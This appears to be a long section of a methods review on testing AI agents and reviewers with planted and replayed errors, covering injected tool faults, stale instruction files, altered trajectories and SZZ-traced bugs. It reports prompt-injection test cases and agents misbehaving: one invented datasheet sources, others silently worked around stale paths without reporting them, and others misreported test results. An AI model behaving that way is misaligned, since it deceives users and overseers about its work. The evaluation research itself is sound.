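The main objection to all these benchmarks is that nobody has shown that their errors match those in real documents. Litvak calls this the most important limitation of the psychology study and divides it into two problems. Planted errors may be unlike real ones, and nobody knows how common each type of real error is. Zubeldia and colleagues also accept that their error types may not occur in realistic proportions.

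He and colleagues best address whether planted errors resemble real ones. Their experts based the planted errors on real errors, and they compared the benchmark with 50 real documents that contained 187 known errors. The real documents averaged 3.7 errors each and the benchmark documents 4.2. Errors of general knowledge made up 55% of the real errors and 43% of the planted ones, while reasoning errors made up 18% of the real errors and 27% of the planted ones. He and colleagues deliberately shifted the mix to balance the categories.

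That shift makes little difference to the scores. Qwen3-14B caught 50% of the general errors, 33% of those that need specialist financial knowledge and 23% of the reasoning errors. It caught 37.5% of all errors with the benchmark's mix and would catch about 40% with the mix in the real documents.

The real mix is uncertain because the people who compiled it may have missed some errors. Two finance students who reviewed 100 of the benchmark documents found 61% of the general errors, 45% of the specialist ones and 44% of the reasoning errors. If the compilers found real errors at the same rates, the true shares would be about 47%, 32% and 21%, which is closer to the benchmark's mix.

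Litvak proposes a similar correction for scientific papers. AI reviewers would search real papers for errors, and the tester would divide the number of errors found of each type by the reviewers' catch rate for planted errors of that type. If the reviewers found 30 wrong calculations with a catch rate of 60%, and 10 missing disclosures with a catch rate of 10%, the estimates would be 50 and 100. This is Mills's formula applied to one type at a time, so it still assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. False alarms would inflate the estimates, and Litvak points out that the method fails for errors that no system catches, because the catch rate is then zero.

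Xi and colleagues answer part of the objection differently, arguing that fixed lists leave out some kinds of mistake and that errors tied to a paper's own claims are more relevant to it. They also asked machine-learning researchers to check 58 of the errors, and 57 were valid. But a valid error isn't necessarily one that a scientist would make. The models' errors were meant to undermine a claim, whereas a scientist's mistake often supports the claim, since people tend to look harder for errors when a result disappoints them. Using papers withdrawn because of genuine errors would avoid this problem, although Xi and colleagues note that the withdrawal notices often don't specify the error.

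None of these replies shows that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones of the same type. The comparison by He and colleagues covers the number and types of errors, not how hard they are to notice. The researchers could test this directly by running the same models on the 50 real documents, for which they already have a list of 187 errors.

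## How are faults planted in an agent's tools, workspace and step-by-step record?

An agent gathers information as it works, so one wrong reply early on can lead to errors in every later step. Testers can imitate this by changing what a tool returns, leaving something misleading in the workspace, or altering one step of a recorded run. These flaws are harder to score than an error in a document because the agent's choices determine which evidence it sees.

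### Changing a tool's reply

Suppose one of the billing company's customers pays in euros and owes a late fee of €1,000. The contract says to convert fees at the exchange rate on the last day of the month. On 31 March the rate is $1.12 per euro, but when the agent asks a currency service for it, the tester's software intercepts the reply and substitutes an old one:

```
{"pair": "EUR/USD", "rate": 1.08, "date": "2026-02-27"}
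```

The agent will report a fee of $1,080 instead of $1,120 unless it notices the date. If the tester also changes the date to 31 March, nobody could find the error without another source, such as a euro payment in the bank's file converted at 1.12 that day.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes software that automates tests of this kind. The software runs the agent once with its real tools and stores every reply from them. It then runs the agent on the same task again, serving the stored replies but changing one of them. Any call that the agent didn't make the first time goes to the real tool. The rest of the set-up is the same, so the changed reply probably explains any difference in behaviour.

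If a tester changes only one reply, an agent that asks for the exchange rate a second time will get the correct one, whereas a service with outdated records would usually return the same wrong rate. A tester who wants to imitate such a service should change every matching reply.

The software includes twelve types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. Mazumder and Lia tested them on five agents: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two set-ups, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

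| Group | Fault | What the agent should do | Average passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | The reply takes too long | Admit that it has no answer | 8.6 |
| Failed call | The tool returns an error | Report the error | 9.4 |
| Failed call | The tool denies permission | Report this and not work around it | 8.8 |
| Failed call | A field is missing or has a new name | Notice the mismatch | 10.0 |
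| Bad data | The value is out of date | Say that it may be outdated | 5.0 |
| Bad data | Two tools contradict each other | Report the conflict | 5.2 |
| Bad data | The reply answers a different question | Notice the mismatch | 4.6 |
| Bad data | The reply is empty, with no error | Treat the data as missing | 4.2 |
| Attack | The reply contains a hidden instruction | Ignore it | 10.0 |
| Attack | The tool's description contains a hidden instruction | Ignore it | 9.2 |
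| Attack | The reply contains an invented fact | Not repeat it | 9.8 |
| Attack | The reply asks for user data to be sent to an attacker | Not send it | 7.8 |

The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with failed calls and 92% of those with attacks, but only 48% of those with bad data. An error message makes it obvious that something has gone wrong. A stale reply has the usual format and a plausible value, so the agent has to check the date without prompting. It has to compare a reply with an earlier one to spot a contradiction. It may also mistake an empty reply for an answer, such as concluding that nobody paid when the bank's system returns an empty list of payments.

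In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. The other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

Software around the agent can handle some failed calls. When Mazumder and Lia added a component that automatically retried failed calls, Llama went from passing 3 of the 10 timeout scenarios to passing all 10. Its result on stale data hardly changed (4 passes before, 3 after). A planted timeout therefore tests the surrounding software as much as the agent's care, so stale data is the better choice for testing the agent itself.

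Mazumder and Lia treat the weakness on bad data as a hypothesis, because they wrote those scenarios themselves. Most of the failed calls came from an existing benchmark, so the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Most of the models are old, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did considerably better than the others on bad data, passing 29 of 40 scenarios. Each fault also had only ten scenarios. Llama passed 8 of the 10 server errors in the main test but only 5 when Mazumder and Lia reran them without any fixes.

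### Did the agent have evidence against the fault?

Suppose two agents report the $1,080 fee. One never opened the bank's file. The other read the line in it with the 1.12 conversion and used 1.08 anyway. Both count as misses in the catch rate, so the rate doesn't distinguish failing to look for evidence from failing to use it.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a benchmark around this distinction. Let $T_E$ be the step by which the agent has received enough evidence to refute the fault, and $T_S$ the first step after the fault that depends on the affected fact. The evidence arrives

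$$\text{in time if } T_E < T_S, \qquad \text{too late if } T_S < T_E < \infty, \qquad \text{never if } T_E = \infty$$

The researchers included a fault only after finding a way for the agent to get the evidence in time with its ordinary tools. So an agent that never gets the evidence has missed a chance to get it.

In one of the four types of fault, an airline's AI agent asks the booking system to change a flight. The system reports success but leaves the reservation as it was, which the agent can discover by opening the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation, usually by telling the customer that the flight had been changed. Evidence that the change had failed arrived in time in only 17 of those 101 runs. It arrived too late in 27 and never arrived in 57, so those 84 runs don't show an agent ignoring contrary evidence.

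DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna differed mostly in whether they checked the false confirmation. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reopened the reservation and relied on the confirmation in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the confirmation only once.

Whether agents checked also depended on small details of the set-up. When He, Dong and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, agents read it back in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the fault in all 115, up from 76. One line in a tool's description or instructions could therefore change an agent's catch rate a lot, so a tester should copy these exactly from the real system.

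Agents also missed a fault when they had the evidence to detect it. Another fault changed the date of a return flight so that it conflicted with the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same reply, but agents used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

The timing also affects how to score a correction. In 26 of the 27 runs where evidence that the reservation was unchanged came too late, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end. A tester who read only the last message would count these as catches, although the agent had already misinformed the customer. The tester should therefore record when the agent caught the flaw. In the billing example, an agent that finds the right exchange rate after sending the invoice has caught the flaw too late to prevent the mistake.

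Automated scoring can easily mistake the presence of a fault for reliance on it. He, Dong and colleagues gave a language model the details of each fault and asked it to judge the runs. The model gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault, and wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them.

### Tools that misdescribe their results

A tool can work correctly and still mislead the agent, because the agent reads only a text description of what the tool did. The code that writes this description is called a formatter. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies faulty formatters in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search its historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the tool fetched 20 of the 4,772 matches and its output began "Found 20 document(s)".

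Jeffries examined four defects. Two were live when the study began, and a third had caused an incident in which the agent cited the wrong item. A reviewer had caught the fourth before release, and Jeffries recreated it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered questions from the same results, once with a misleading description and once with a clear one. The table shows the share of answers that contained a false or unsupported claim.

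| Defect | History | Misleading description | Clear description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search of the "full text" stops after a million characters | Live | 100% | 8% |
| The output omits the total number of matches | Live | 62% | 0% |
| An estimated page number looks exact | Caught before release | 100% | 20% |
| Document numbers look like scan numbers | Caused an incident | 100% | 94% |

These defects are good models for planted flaws because most misled or could have misled real users. In the billing example, the tester could make the payment search return the first 50 of March's 312 payments under the heading "Found 50 payments". The agent might then charge late fees to customers who had paid.

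However, the high error rates are weak evidence that the models were careless. Each model received one tool result and had to answer without making another call, so it couldn't discover that the search had stopped early. A tester who wants to measure care has to give the model a way to check whether the results are complete. For example, the tester could let the billing agent search one week at a time or compare the 50 payments with the total on the bank's statement.

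Reviewers have the same problem if they see only the tool's output. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked the three models whether the output supported it. For the first three defects, the models accepted the answer in all 90 judgements with the misleading description and rejected it in all 90 with the clear one. In a separate test on 46 false answers written by agents, reviewers still accepted 61% when they received the missing facts but were asked only whether the answer was "supported". They rejected every one when asked whether it was correct.

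Some of the clear descriptions added facts but also told the agent what not to claim, so part of the improvement may come from those instructions. Because Jeffries chose cases that would trigger the defects, the percentages are a poor measure of how often users would encounter them.

### Misleading files in the workspace

A tester can also plant a flaw in the files an agent uses to understand its workspace. For example, a function named `all_payments` might silently return no more than 500 payments. An agent that trusts the name without reading the function will miss the limit and calculate the wrong fees in any month with more than 500 payments.

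Many software projects contain an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load at the start of every session. These files go out of date when developers move code and forget to update them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) found three outdated lines in active projects and tested how they affected Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. One line gave a command for running tests, one the location of some code, and one the steps for adding a component. Each had been correct until the developers moved a file or folder.

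The agents had to fix 22 bugs planted in the same projects. In each case, the researchers compared the outdated line with a corrected one and with a version of the file that left it out, across 732 runs in total. Agents used the outdated path in 78 of 80 runs with the test command, 55 of 80 with the list of steps, and none of 84 with the code location. This seems to be because every bug fix involved running tests, but no task required the file in the outdated location. A planted flaw of this kind has to be somewhere the task will lead the agent, because otherwise the agent can get a good result without encountering it.

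The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The result was especially misleading because the agents had shortened the output with a second command, and the computer reported that the second command had succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests. This never happened with the corrected command.

Agents nearly always fixed the bug anyway, so a tester who looked only at the repaired code would have found no effect. In the 133 runs where agents used an outdated path, they found the right one 130 times but mentioned the problem in their final report only 21 times. They never corrected the instruction file or suggested that anyone should. The catch rate is 98% if recovery counts as a catch and 16% if the agent has to tell the user. Only the second rate matters to a company that wants to know about the mistake,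 because the next agent will read the same outdated line.

Whether Sonnet mentioned the outdated test command also seemed to depend on when it encountered the problem. When the bug report named the broken function, Sonnet usually encountered the problem while checking its repair, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. When the bug report was vaguer, it encountered the problem while first reproducing the bug and never mentioned it afterwards. Mehtiyev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of report described different bugs, so something else about the bugs could explain the difference.

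The corrected file is a better clean control than the one with the line removed. Without the line, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of the 80 runs that involved adding a component. With the test command removed, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests and made about as many extra tool calls as it did with the outdated command.

### Altering one step and regenerating the rest

To test a reviewer of an agent's work, a tester can put a mistake into one step of a successful run's trajectory. The later steps then have to be regenerated. Suppose the agent looked up the exchange rate in step 3, calculated the fee in step 4 and wrote the invoice in step 5. If the tester changes the rate in step 3 to 1.08 but leaves the later steps unchanged, the fee will still be $1,120, and the reviewer can spot the contradiction without knowing the right rate. If the agent continues from the altered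 step instead, it will calculate $1,080 and put that on the invoice.

The agent may also react to the mistake in ways a tester wouldn't think of, such as looking for a second rate, explaining away an odd total, or noticing the error and correcting it. Regenerating the later steps captures these reactions in the record.

Two studies have used this method to produce training data for models that find the causes of failures in teams of agents. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with tasks that the teams had solved correctly. It then reran each task while a language model either changed what a chosen agent was told, so that the agent would make a mistake, or replaced the agent's answer with a faulty one. The mistakes followed a list of 14 failure types, such as withholding information from another agent or skipping a check, that other researchers had compiled from more than 150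 real runs. *Aegis* kept only the runs that ended in failure, 9,533 in total.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, chose steps of a successful run at random, corrupted one at a time, and simulated everything after it. They too kept the result only if the run now failed. They also did the reverse with runs that had failed without any interference. Starting from the first step, a language model that knew the right answer proposed a correction for each step, and the researchers simulated the rest of the run from there. If $\Omega$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and $R(\tau, t, a'_t)$ is the run $\tau$ continued from step $t$ with the corrected action $a'_t$, then the decisive error in a failed run is at step

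$$t^* = \min \{\, t : \Omega(R(\tau, t, a'_t)) = 1 \,\}$$

This second procedure helps testers find mistakes that agents made on their own, but the results depend on how good the proposed corrections are.

Keeping only failed runs removes every mistake that the agent noticed and repaired, so the set can't be used to measure how often agents catch their own errors. It also removes process mistakes that leave the final answer intact, such as emailing an invoice before the accountant has approved it. The remaining errors may be a good test for a reviewer, since the working agent missed all of them.

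A run may also fail for a reason other than the planted mistake. Kong, Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by turning off the random variation in the agents' answers. But if a planted mistake makes 20% of runs fail, and 5% of the others would fail anyway, then 24% of runs fail in total and one in six of those failures is labelled with the wrong cause. Testers can estimate the rate of chance failures by continuing the original run several times from the same step without changing anything.

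These artificial failures seem to differ from natural ones. When Kong and colleagues trained a model, Qwen2.5-14B, on their faulty trajectories, its F1 score for identifying the responsible agent rose from 36% to 77% on held-out runs made in the same way. On Who&When, a collection of failures labelled by people, it rose only from 50% to 51%. With longer training, models kept improving on the artificial failures but got worse on Who&When. Kong and colleagues suspect that the models were learning the style of the synthetic data, which would mean the planted mistakes contained giveaways. The two collections also cover different tasks and teams of agents, which could account for some of the gap.

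### Detectors that match the planted fault

A tester can give a detector a perfect score by planting exactly the fault the detector was designed to find. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, developed their detector after an agent gave correct datasheet values for electronic components without opening any of the datasheets, and invented the source text. A person discovered this by reading the record of the agent's tool calls.

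Ye and Lin's detector examines runs that gave the right value. It flags a run if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet, or if it navigated but never searched the text or extracted a table. To test the detector, they planted 50 faults by withholding those tools, and it found all 50. They acknowledge that the test's design guaranteed this result. They didn't measure how well the detector would find an agent that used all the right tools and still gave a wrong answer.

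The other half of their test, on 207 clean runs, is more informative. The detector raised no false alarms, so the true false alarm rate is probably below about 1.5% if the runs were independent. In live use, the detector had been applied to only 14 jobs that could have triggered it, and it flagged none.

The billing company could make the same mistake by writing a rule that flags any exchange rate more than a day old and then testing it with old rates. The rule would catch all of them but would still miss any wrong rate with a current date. The test would be more informative if the faults were chosen by someone who doesn't know the rule, or taken from a list that predates it.

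*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested a reviewer called Sauron on 637 pairs of runs by personal-assistant agents. Each pair contained a run with a planted fault and a clean control from the same episode. The faults belonged to 13 families, 12 of which came from an existing classification of agent failures. They included invented claims and mismatches between what the agent did and what it saved. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls.

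Sauron also found failures that nobody had planted. In 100 other runs, people had judged whether the agent met each of 2,586 criteria, and Sauron caught 97% of the criteria they judged unmet. But it works from a list of criteria, such as whether the agent consulted a particular bank account before reporting a total. A reviewer without the list would have to work out that the account mattered.

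## How are genuine errors that were discovered later replayed?

Every bug fix in a software project records a genuine mistake that somebody overlooked for a while. A tester can use the fix to restore the project to its state before anyone noticed the mistake, then see whether an agent notices it. The mistake is realistic because a programmer actually made it. The hard parts are finding the right moment in the project's history and removing everything people wrote once they knew about the mistake.

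Suppose a programmer changes the billing program in March so that the accountant can give a customer more time to pay. The program stores the new date in a field called `extended_due`, but the late-fee code, which is in another file, still reads the old field, `due`. A customer called Bell has an $8,000 invoice due on 1 April, gets an extension to 30 April and pays on 10 May. Bell is only 10 days late and owes no fee, but the program counts 39 days from the old due date and charges $160. Bell complains in June. The programmer then corrects the late-fee code and adds a test based on Bell's invoice.

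A tester can replay this fault in five steps:

1. Find the fix, which is the June change to the late-fee code.
2. Trace the fix back to the change that introduced the fault, in March.
3. Restore the program as it stood then. A reviewer gets the March change to review. A working agent gets the program and files from the end of May and writes the monthly report of late fees.
4. Remove everything written with hindsight, including Bell's complaint, the corrected code and the new test.
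5. Run the June test on the restored program to confirm that it still charges Bell $160.

The accountant's April message granting the extension has to stay, because it is the evidence a careful agent could use to find the error.

### Tracing a fix to its cause

Programmers save their work in commits, each a record of changes with a date and a message. The usual way to trace a bug's origin from its fix is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It finds the earlier commit that last changed each line the fix deleted or altered, and treats those commits as the source of the bug.

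SZZ would trace the billing fault to the wrong commit, because the line that the programmer altered in June was written years earlier, when the company gave no extensions and the line was correct. The tester would then restore a version of the program that didn't have the fault. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the Linux kernel in which the fix and the commit that introduced the bug changed completely different files in over 13% of cases, so this problem isn't rare.

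The method also wrongly identifies commits that only reformatted or reorganised a line as the source of the bug, along with commits that last changed lines the programmer happened to tidy up while fixing it. Variants of the method ignore some of these changes. But if a fix only adds code, there is no old line to look up.

To measure how often SZZ is right, researchers need bugs whose origin they already know. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, searched 19.6 million commits for messages such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d", where "e58f75d" identifies the commit that introduced the bug. After checking the candidates by hand, they had 1,930 fixes, about one in 10,000 commits.

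Kondo and colleagues tested several methods on 79 of these fixes, all in Java projects. Basic SZZ found 66% of the commits the developers had named, but only 28% of the commits it flagged were right. A variant that flags only the most recent candidate found 47% and was right 54% of the time. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5 with no instructions on how to search, found 78% and was right 77% of the time. It usually read the list of past commits, then opened the promising ones.

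Even developers sometimes name the wrong commit. Kondo and colleagues examined all 22 cases in which the agent had disagreed with the developer's answer at least once. The agent was wrong in 6 and the developer in 7, while the other 9 were ambiguous or incomplete. After the researchers corrected or removed the doubtful cases, the agent found 94% of the remaining commits. That figure is probably a little too high, because nobody checked for wrong labels where the agent had agreed with the developer.

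In four of the ambiguous cases, as in the billing fault, an early commit contained a weakness that did no harm until a later commit changed how the program used the code. In all four, a test passed before the later commit and failed after it. In such cases, a tester should restore the project to the time of the later commit, since a reviewer of the earlier one might have had no reason to object.

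SZZ struggles with fixes that only add code, which limits the mistakes a tester can replay. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools in nine configurations on 279 small artificial project histories. No configuration solved any of the 17 cases in which the bug was an omission or a deletion. In the 14 of those cases where the fix only added code, none identified any commit as the cause. Artificial histories can't show how common such bugs are. But agents in FeatureArc often missed cases or left parts unfinished, so a set of bugs traced with SZZ is likely to lack an important kind of mistake.

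### Which moment to restore

Some testers avoid tracing an error to its origin by reversing its fix in the current code. Chen and colleagues used the same method to get examples for training their bug-writing model. Repair benchmarks such as SWE-bench use the project as it stood just before the fix, when someone had already reported the problem. Neither approach recreates the project as it was when the mistake first went unnoticed.

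| State of the billing program | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Today's code with the June fix reversed | It runs with current software, and the tester needn't trace anything | Newer code that handles extensions correctly may show up the mistake |
| June, just before the fix | The fault is certainly there | Bell's complaint may be in the files, and months of other work surround the fault |
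| March, when the fault entered | A reviewer sees the same change and explanation as the original reviewer | The tester has to trace the fault and get old software running |

Suppose that by October the reminder letters, the customer portal and the monthly report all use `current_due_date`, a function that didn't exist in March. If the tester reverses the June fix, the late-fee code becomes the only part of the program that reads `due` directly. An agent could notice that inconsistency without thinking about extensions.

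Recreating the original situation also preserves whatever misled people at the time. In Yang, He and colleagues' *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), one replayed bug came from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers. A code comment and the programmer's description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, but a faulty condition meant the code didn't do it. Every model accepted that condition.

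### Removing hindsight

A copy of a project normally includes its later history, so an agent that lists all the commits could read the fix. Yang and colleagues kept the history up to the reviewed change, deleted everything later, and didn't tell the agents that there was a bug.

Fix messages contain subtler clues about where a bug came from. All 79 messages that Kondo and colleagues used named the commit that introduced the bug, and 32 also contained other clues. Seventeen described the change that had caused the bug, 11 linked to a related discussion, 6 identified the person responsible and 5 gave a date or period. One programmer thanked a colleague for reporting the bug and added "apologies from me for introducing". The researchers removed these clues but kept the description of the symptoms, because their agent had to trace a known bug. A tester who wants to know whether an agent notices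 a bug has to remove that description as well.

The rest of the workspace needs the same treatment. In the billing example, a bank file that runs into June would show the company refunding Bell's $160. A customer list exported in July might have a note about the dispute. The computer's clock and the versions of installed software can also reveal that the "March" project is a reconstruction.

The internet is harder to close off. Yang and colleagues restricted access, told the agents not to cheat, and found no cheating when they examined the records with an AI's help. But one of their agents retrieved about 25 archived web pages while reviewing a change to a video downloader. It used them legitimately, to test the code, but the restriction evidently left enough of the web within reach that an agent could look up the fix.

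### Confirming that the fault reproduces

*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a supposed fault occurs in the restored program. The system starts with a fix whose message names an earlier commit, and takes the tests the programmer changed along with the fix. An agent copies these tests into the old version and gets them to run, without changing the program or the results the tests expect. The system then repeats the run in a fresh environment and does the same for the fixed version.

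If $O_I(t)$ is the result of test $t$ on the version with the fault and $O_F(t)$ its result on the fixed version, the system needs at least one test for which

$$O_I(t) = \text{fail} \quad \text{and} \quad O_F(t) = \text{pass}$$

Finally, a language model reads both changes and judges whether the named commit explains the failure. This check is meant to exclude tests that fail on the old version only because they call a function that didn't exist yet.

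One of the bugs came from Checkmk, which monitors computer networks. Originally, when the program had no information about a connection, it estimated from the traffic whether the connection was working. A programmer reorganising the code replaced the value for "no information" with an empty list. Another part of the program treated the empty list as information and reported the connection as down. Of the five tests that came with the fix, only one failed on the faulty version and so detects the bug.

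People had screened the pairs of commits before the system ran, but only 172 of the 522 candidates survived, a yield of 33%.

| Why a candidate dropped out | Number |
|---|---|
| The tests did not fail on the supposedly faulty version | 141 |
| The agents preparing the tests broke the rules | 64 |
| The old software would not run, or the records were incomplete | 62 |
| The tests failed on the fixed version | 48 |
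| The evidence did not link the failure to the named commit | 35 |

In the 141 cases in the first row, either the named commit had not caused the fault or the tests did not exercise it, so a developer's account is not enough evidence on its own. The rule-breaking in the next row included changing the program, skipping required tests and misreporting results, all mistakes a tester might one day want to replay.

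This check leaves out faults that came without a usable test. Shi and colleagues had already excluded another 145 candidates for that reason. A fault in a billing report may also lack a test, in which case the tester would have to recalculate the fees by hand.

Shi and colleagues selected 83 of the surviving faults and asked agents to find the responsible lines in the change that introduced each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at this, named at least one correct line in 44% of its runs and exactly the right set of lines in 19%. Every change contained a bug, so the experiment didn't measure false alarms.

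### How many replayed bugs do reviewers catch?

Each task in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CRBugBench, is a pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before merging it into the project. In half of the 1,000 public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the programmer fixed it. In the other half, reviewers missed the bug, somebody reported it after the merge, and the researchers used SZZ to trace the fix back to the pull request.

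After running SZZ, the researchers kept the 1,168 traces with the largest shares of blamed lines from a single pull request. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether those lines had introduced the bug, and rejected 37% of the traces. The researchers later checked 40 bugs from the finished collection by hand and found 37 valid.

Ten models reviewed the pull requests. Claude Opus 5 did best, identifying 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that had escaped, counting only its five most important comments. All ten models caught fewer of the escaped bugs.

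Wrong traces could explain part of this gap, because a reviewer can't find a bug that isn't in the change. They would have to make up 19% of the escaped bugs to explain the whole gap for Opus 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which caught 43% of the bugs that reviewers had commented on and 23% of the escaped bugs, they would have to make up almost half. Opus 5 found too many of the escaped bugs for that to be possible. So the bugs that people overlook seem to be harder for models too, and a set built only from reviewers' comments would be too easy.

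The researchers measured these catch rates but not false alarm rates. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and the researchers scored only whether one of them described the known bug. The other comments may have been useful or wrong.

The results were much lower in *CR-Bench-v2*, by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026). They converted problems from SWE-bench into 584 review tasks by tracing each fix to a single earlier pull request. They tested reviewers on only 174 of these, which came from the more carefully screened SWE-bench Verified. The best systems, based on GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found about a third of the known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8%.

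Some of the difference comes from the models, which have improved quickly. In CRBugBench, the average for the two kinds of bug rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5, which came out about five months later. The reviewers in CRBugBench could also search the whole project and run code, while most of those in CR-Bench-v2 worked from a list of the changed lines.

Errors in tracing a bug to the pull request that caused it may also matter. The procedure for CR-Bench-v2 drops a case if the fix traces back to several pull requests, but when it traces back to only one, the procedure doesn't check whether that one caused the bug. If 37% of the traces were wrong, no reviewer could score above 63%. The true share of wrong traces may well be lower, because dropping cases with several candidates removes some of them, and because the benchmark's first version, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha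 and colleagues, 2026), also reports a manual check of the 174 cases.

### Corrected and withdrawn papers

A scientific paper is easier to restore than a program, because the tester only needs the version from before the correction. Finding out exactly what was wrong takes more work.

SPOT, a benchmark that Son and colleagues presented in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The researchers confirmed the errors with the papers' authors and with human annotators, which helps explain why the collection is so small. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the errors it reported were among the 91. Current models may do much better than these 2025 figures.

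*WithdrarXiv* (Rao and colleagues, 2024) is far larger, with more than 14,000 papers that their authors withdrew from the preprint server arXiv. Each comes with the author's comment explaining why, and a language model can sort these comments into ten categories quite reliably. This takes little expert work but doesn't produce an answer key, because an author may write only that the main proof contains an error. A mathematician then has to find the error before anyone can score an agent's review. Papers withdrawn for other reasons, such as a breach of arXiv's policies, may contain no error.

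### Replaying agents' own mistakes

People made most of these errors. To replay agents' mistakes, a tester needs agent work that somebody later had to correct. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such cases among pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex, Devin and GitHub Copilot.

Among 4,505 merged pull requests that could be followed for 30 days, 22.9% had a later fix that changed one of the same files. This overlap was weak evidence of an error in the original change. When people and a language model examined what each fix was for, they found that only 4.5% of the pull requests had a fix that corrected the agent's own change. A further check suggested that about one in ten of these corrections had been misidentified, which would lower the figure to 4.1%.

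This leaves about 200 candidates from a large collection. Nobody has run tests on them to confirm the faults. At the survival rate of Shi and colleagues' candidates, about 67 would remain, enough for a modest test. But the agents wrote this code between December 2024 and July 2025, so its mistakes are those of much weaker models.

It is uncertain whether agents' work needs more fixes than people's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted verified fixes within a month in the same projects and found that the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) instead looked for commits that had introduced bugs, comparing 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with as many by people. It found that the agents' work was about as likely to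 introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Pull requests also usually leave out the user's instructions, the tool results and the agent's messages along the way. A tester can use the code and description they contain to replay a coding error, but not a case where the agent broke an instruction, which was the most common complaint in the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied.

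A company that runs its own agents can save the files, messages and tool results at the start of every task. When the accountant discovers in June that May's report was wrong, the tester can return to the saved state from May without using SZZ. That state would also include the accountant's instructions, so the tester could replay process and report mistakes too.

### What replay cannot avoid

A model may have learned about a public bug in training, and deleting the later history from the workspace wouldn't remove that knowledge. If the model has seen the corrected late-fee code, it could recognise the old version as wrong without working out how extensions affect fees.

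The closest evidence on this comes from the 800 further tasks that Yang and colleagues built from a company's private code, which the models can't have seen in training. Catch rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower on these tasks than on the public ones. But only 23% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% of the public bugs, and this difference accounted for about a fifth of the gap. The private projects were also much larger, averaging over 100,000 source files against about 3,000. Memory may explain some of the remaining gap, but the comparison can't show how much.

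A tester can better judge whether a model has memorized the fixes by comparing its results on bugs fixed before and after the end of its training data, provided that the two groups are otherwise similar. The later bugs are safer to use in any case, but testers have to replace them with each new model. Private mistakes stay usable for longer, as long as nobody publishes them or uses them for training.

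The age of these errors also makes them less realistic. The public tasks in CRBugBench go back to 2015, and the fixes Rosa and colleagues collected date from 2011 to 2020. People who knew their projects well wrote most of that code. An agent could easily make some of their mistakes, such as forgetting that another file reads `due`. Others may have become rare, and an old project contains no examples of an agent claiming to have run tests it never ran.

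The most serious gap is that replay can only use errors that somebody discovered, and mostly those that somebody thought worth fixing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues stopped looking for fixes after 30 days, and half of the fixes they found had arrived within the first week. If Bell had paid the $160 without complaining, the March mistake might still be in the program. A company can find some of the undiscovered errors by auditing old work that nobody has questioned, for example by having the accountant recalculate 200 randomly chosen invoices from the past year. The tester can then replay those errors like any others.

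## How can one check that a planted flaw is valid, findable and not recognisable as a test?

Planted flaws often fail in ways their maker doesn't notice. The change may be harmless, or the supposedly correct version may itself contain a mistake. The five checks below catch most of these problems. They are best done in order, because looking for giveaways is wasted effort if the flaw has no effect.

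| Check | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The flaw changes something that matters | An agent that rightly ignores it gets a miss |
| The oracle is right | The tester marks correct answers as wrong |
| The agent can get enough evidence | No amount of care leads to a catch |
| The clean control is clean | A true report counts as a false alarm |
| Nothing reveals that someone made the flaw | The agent can catch it without checking the work |

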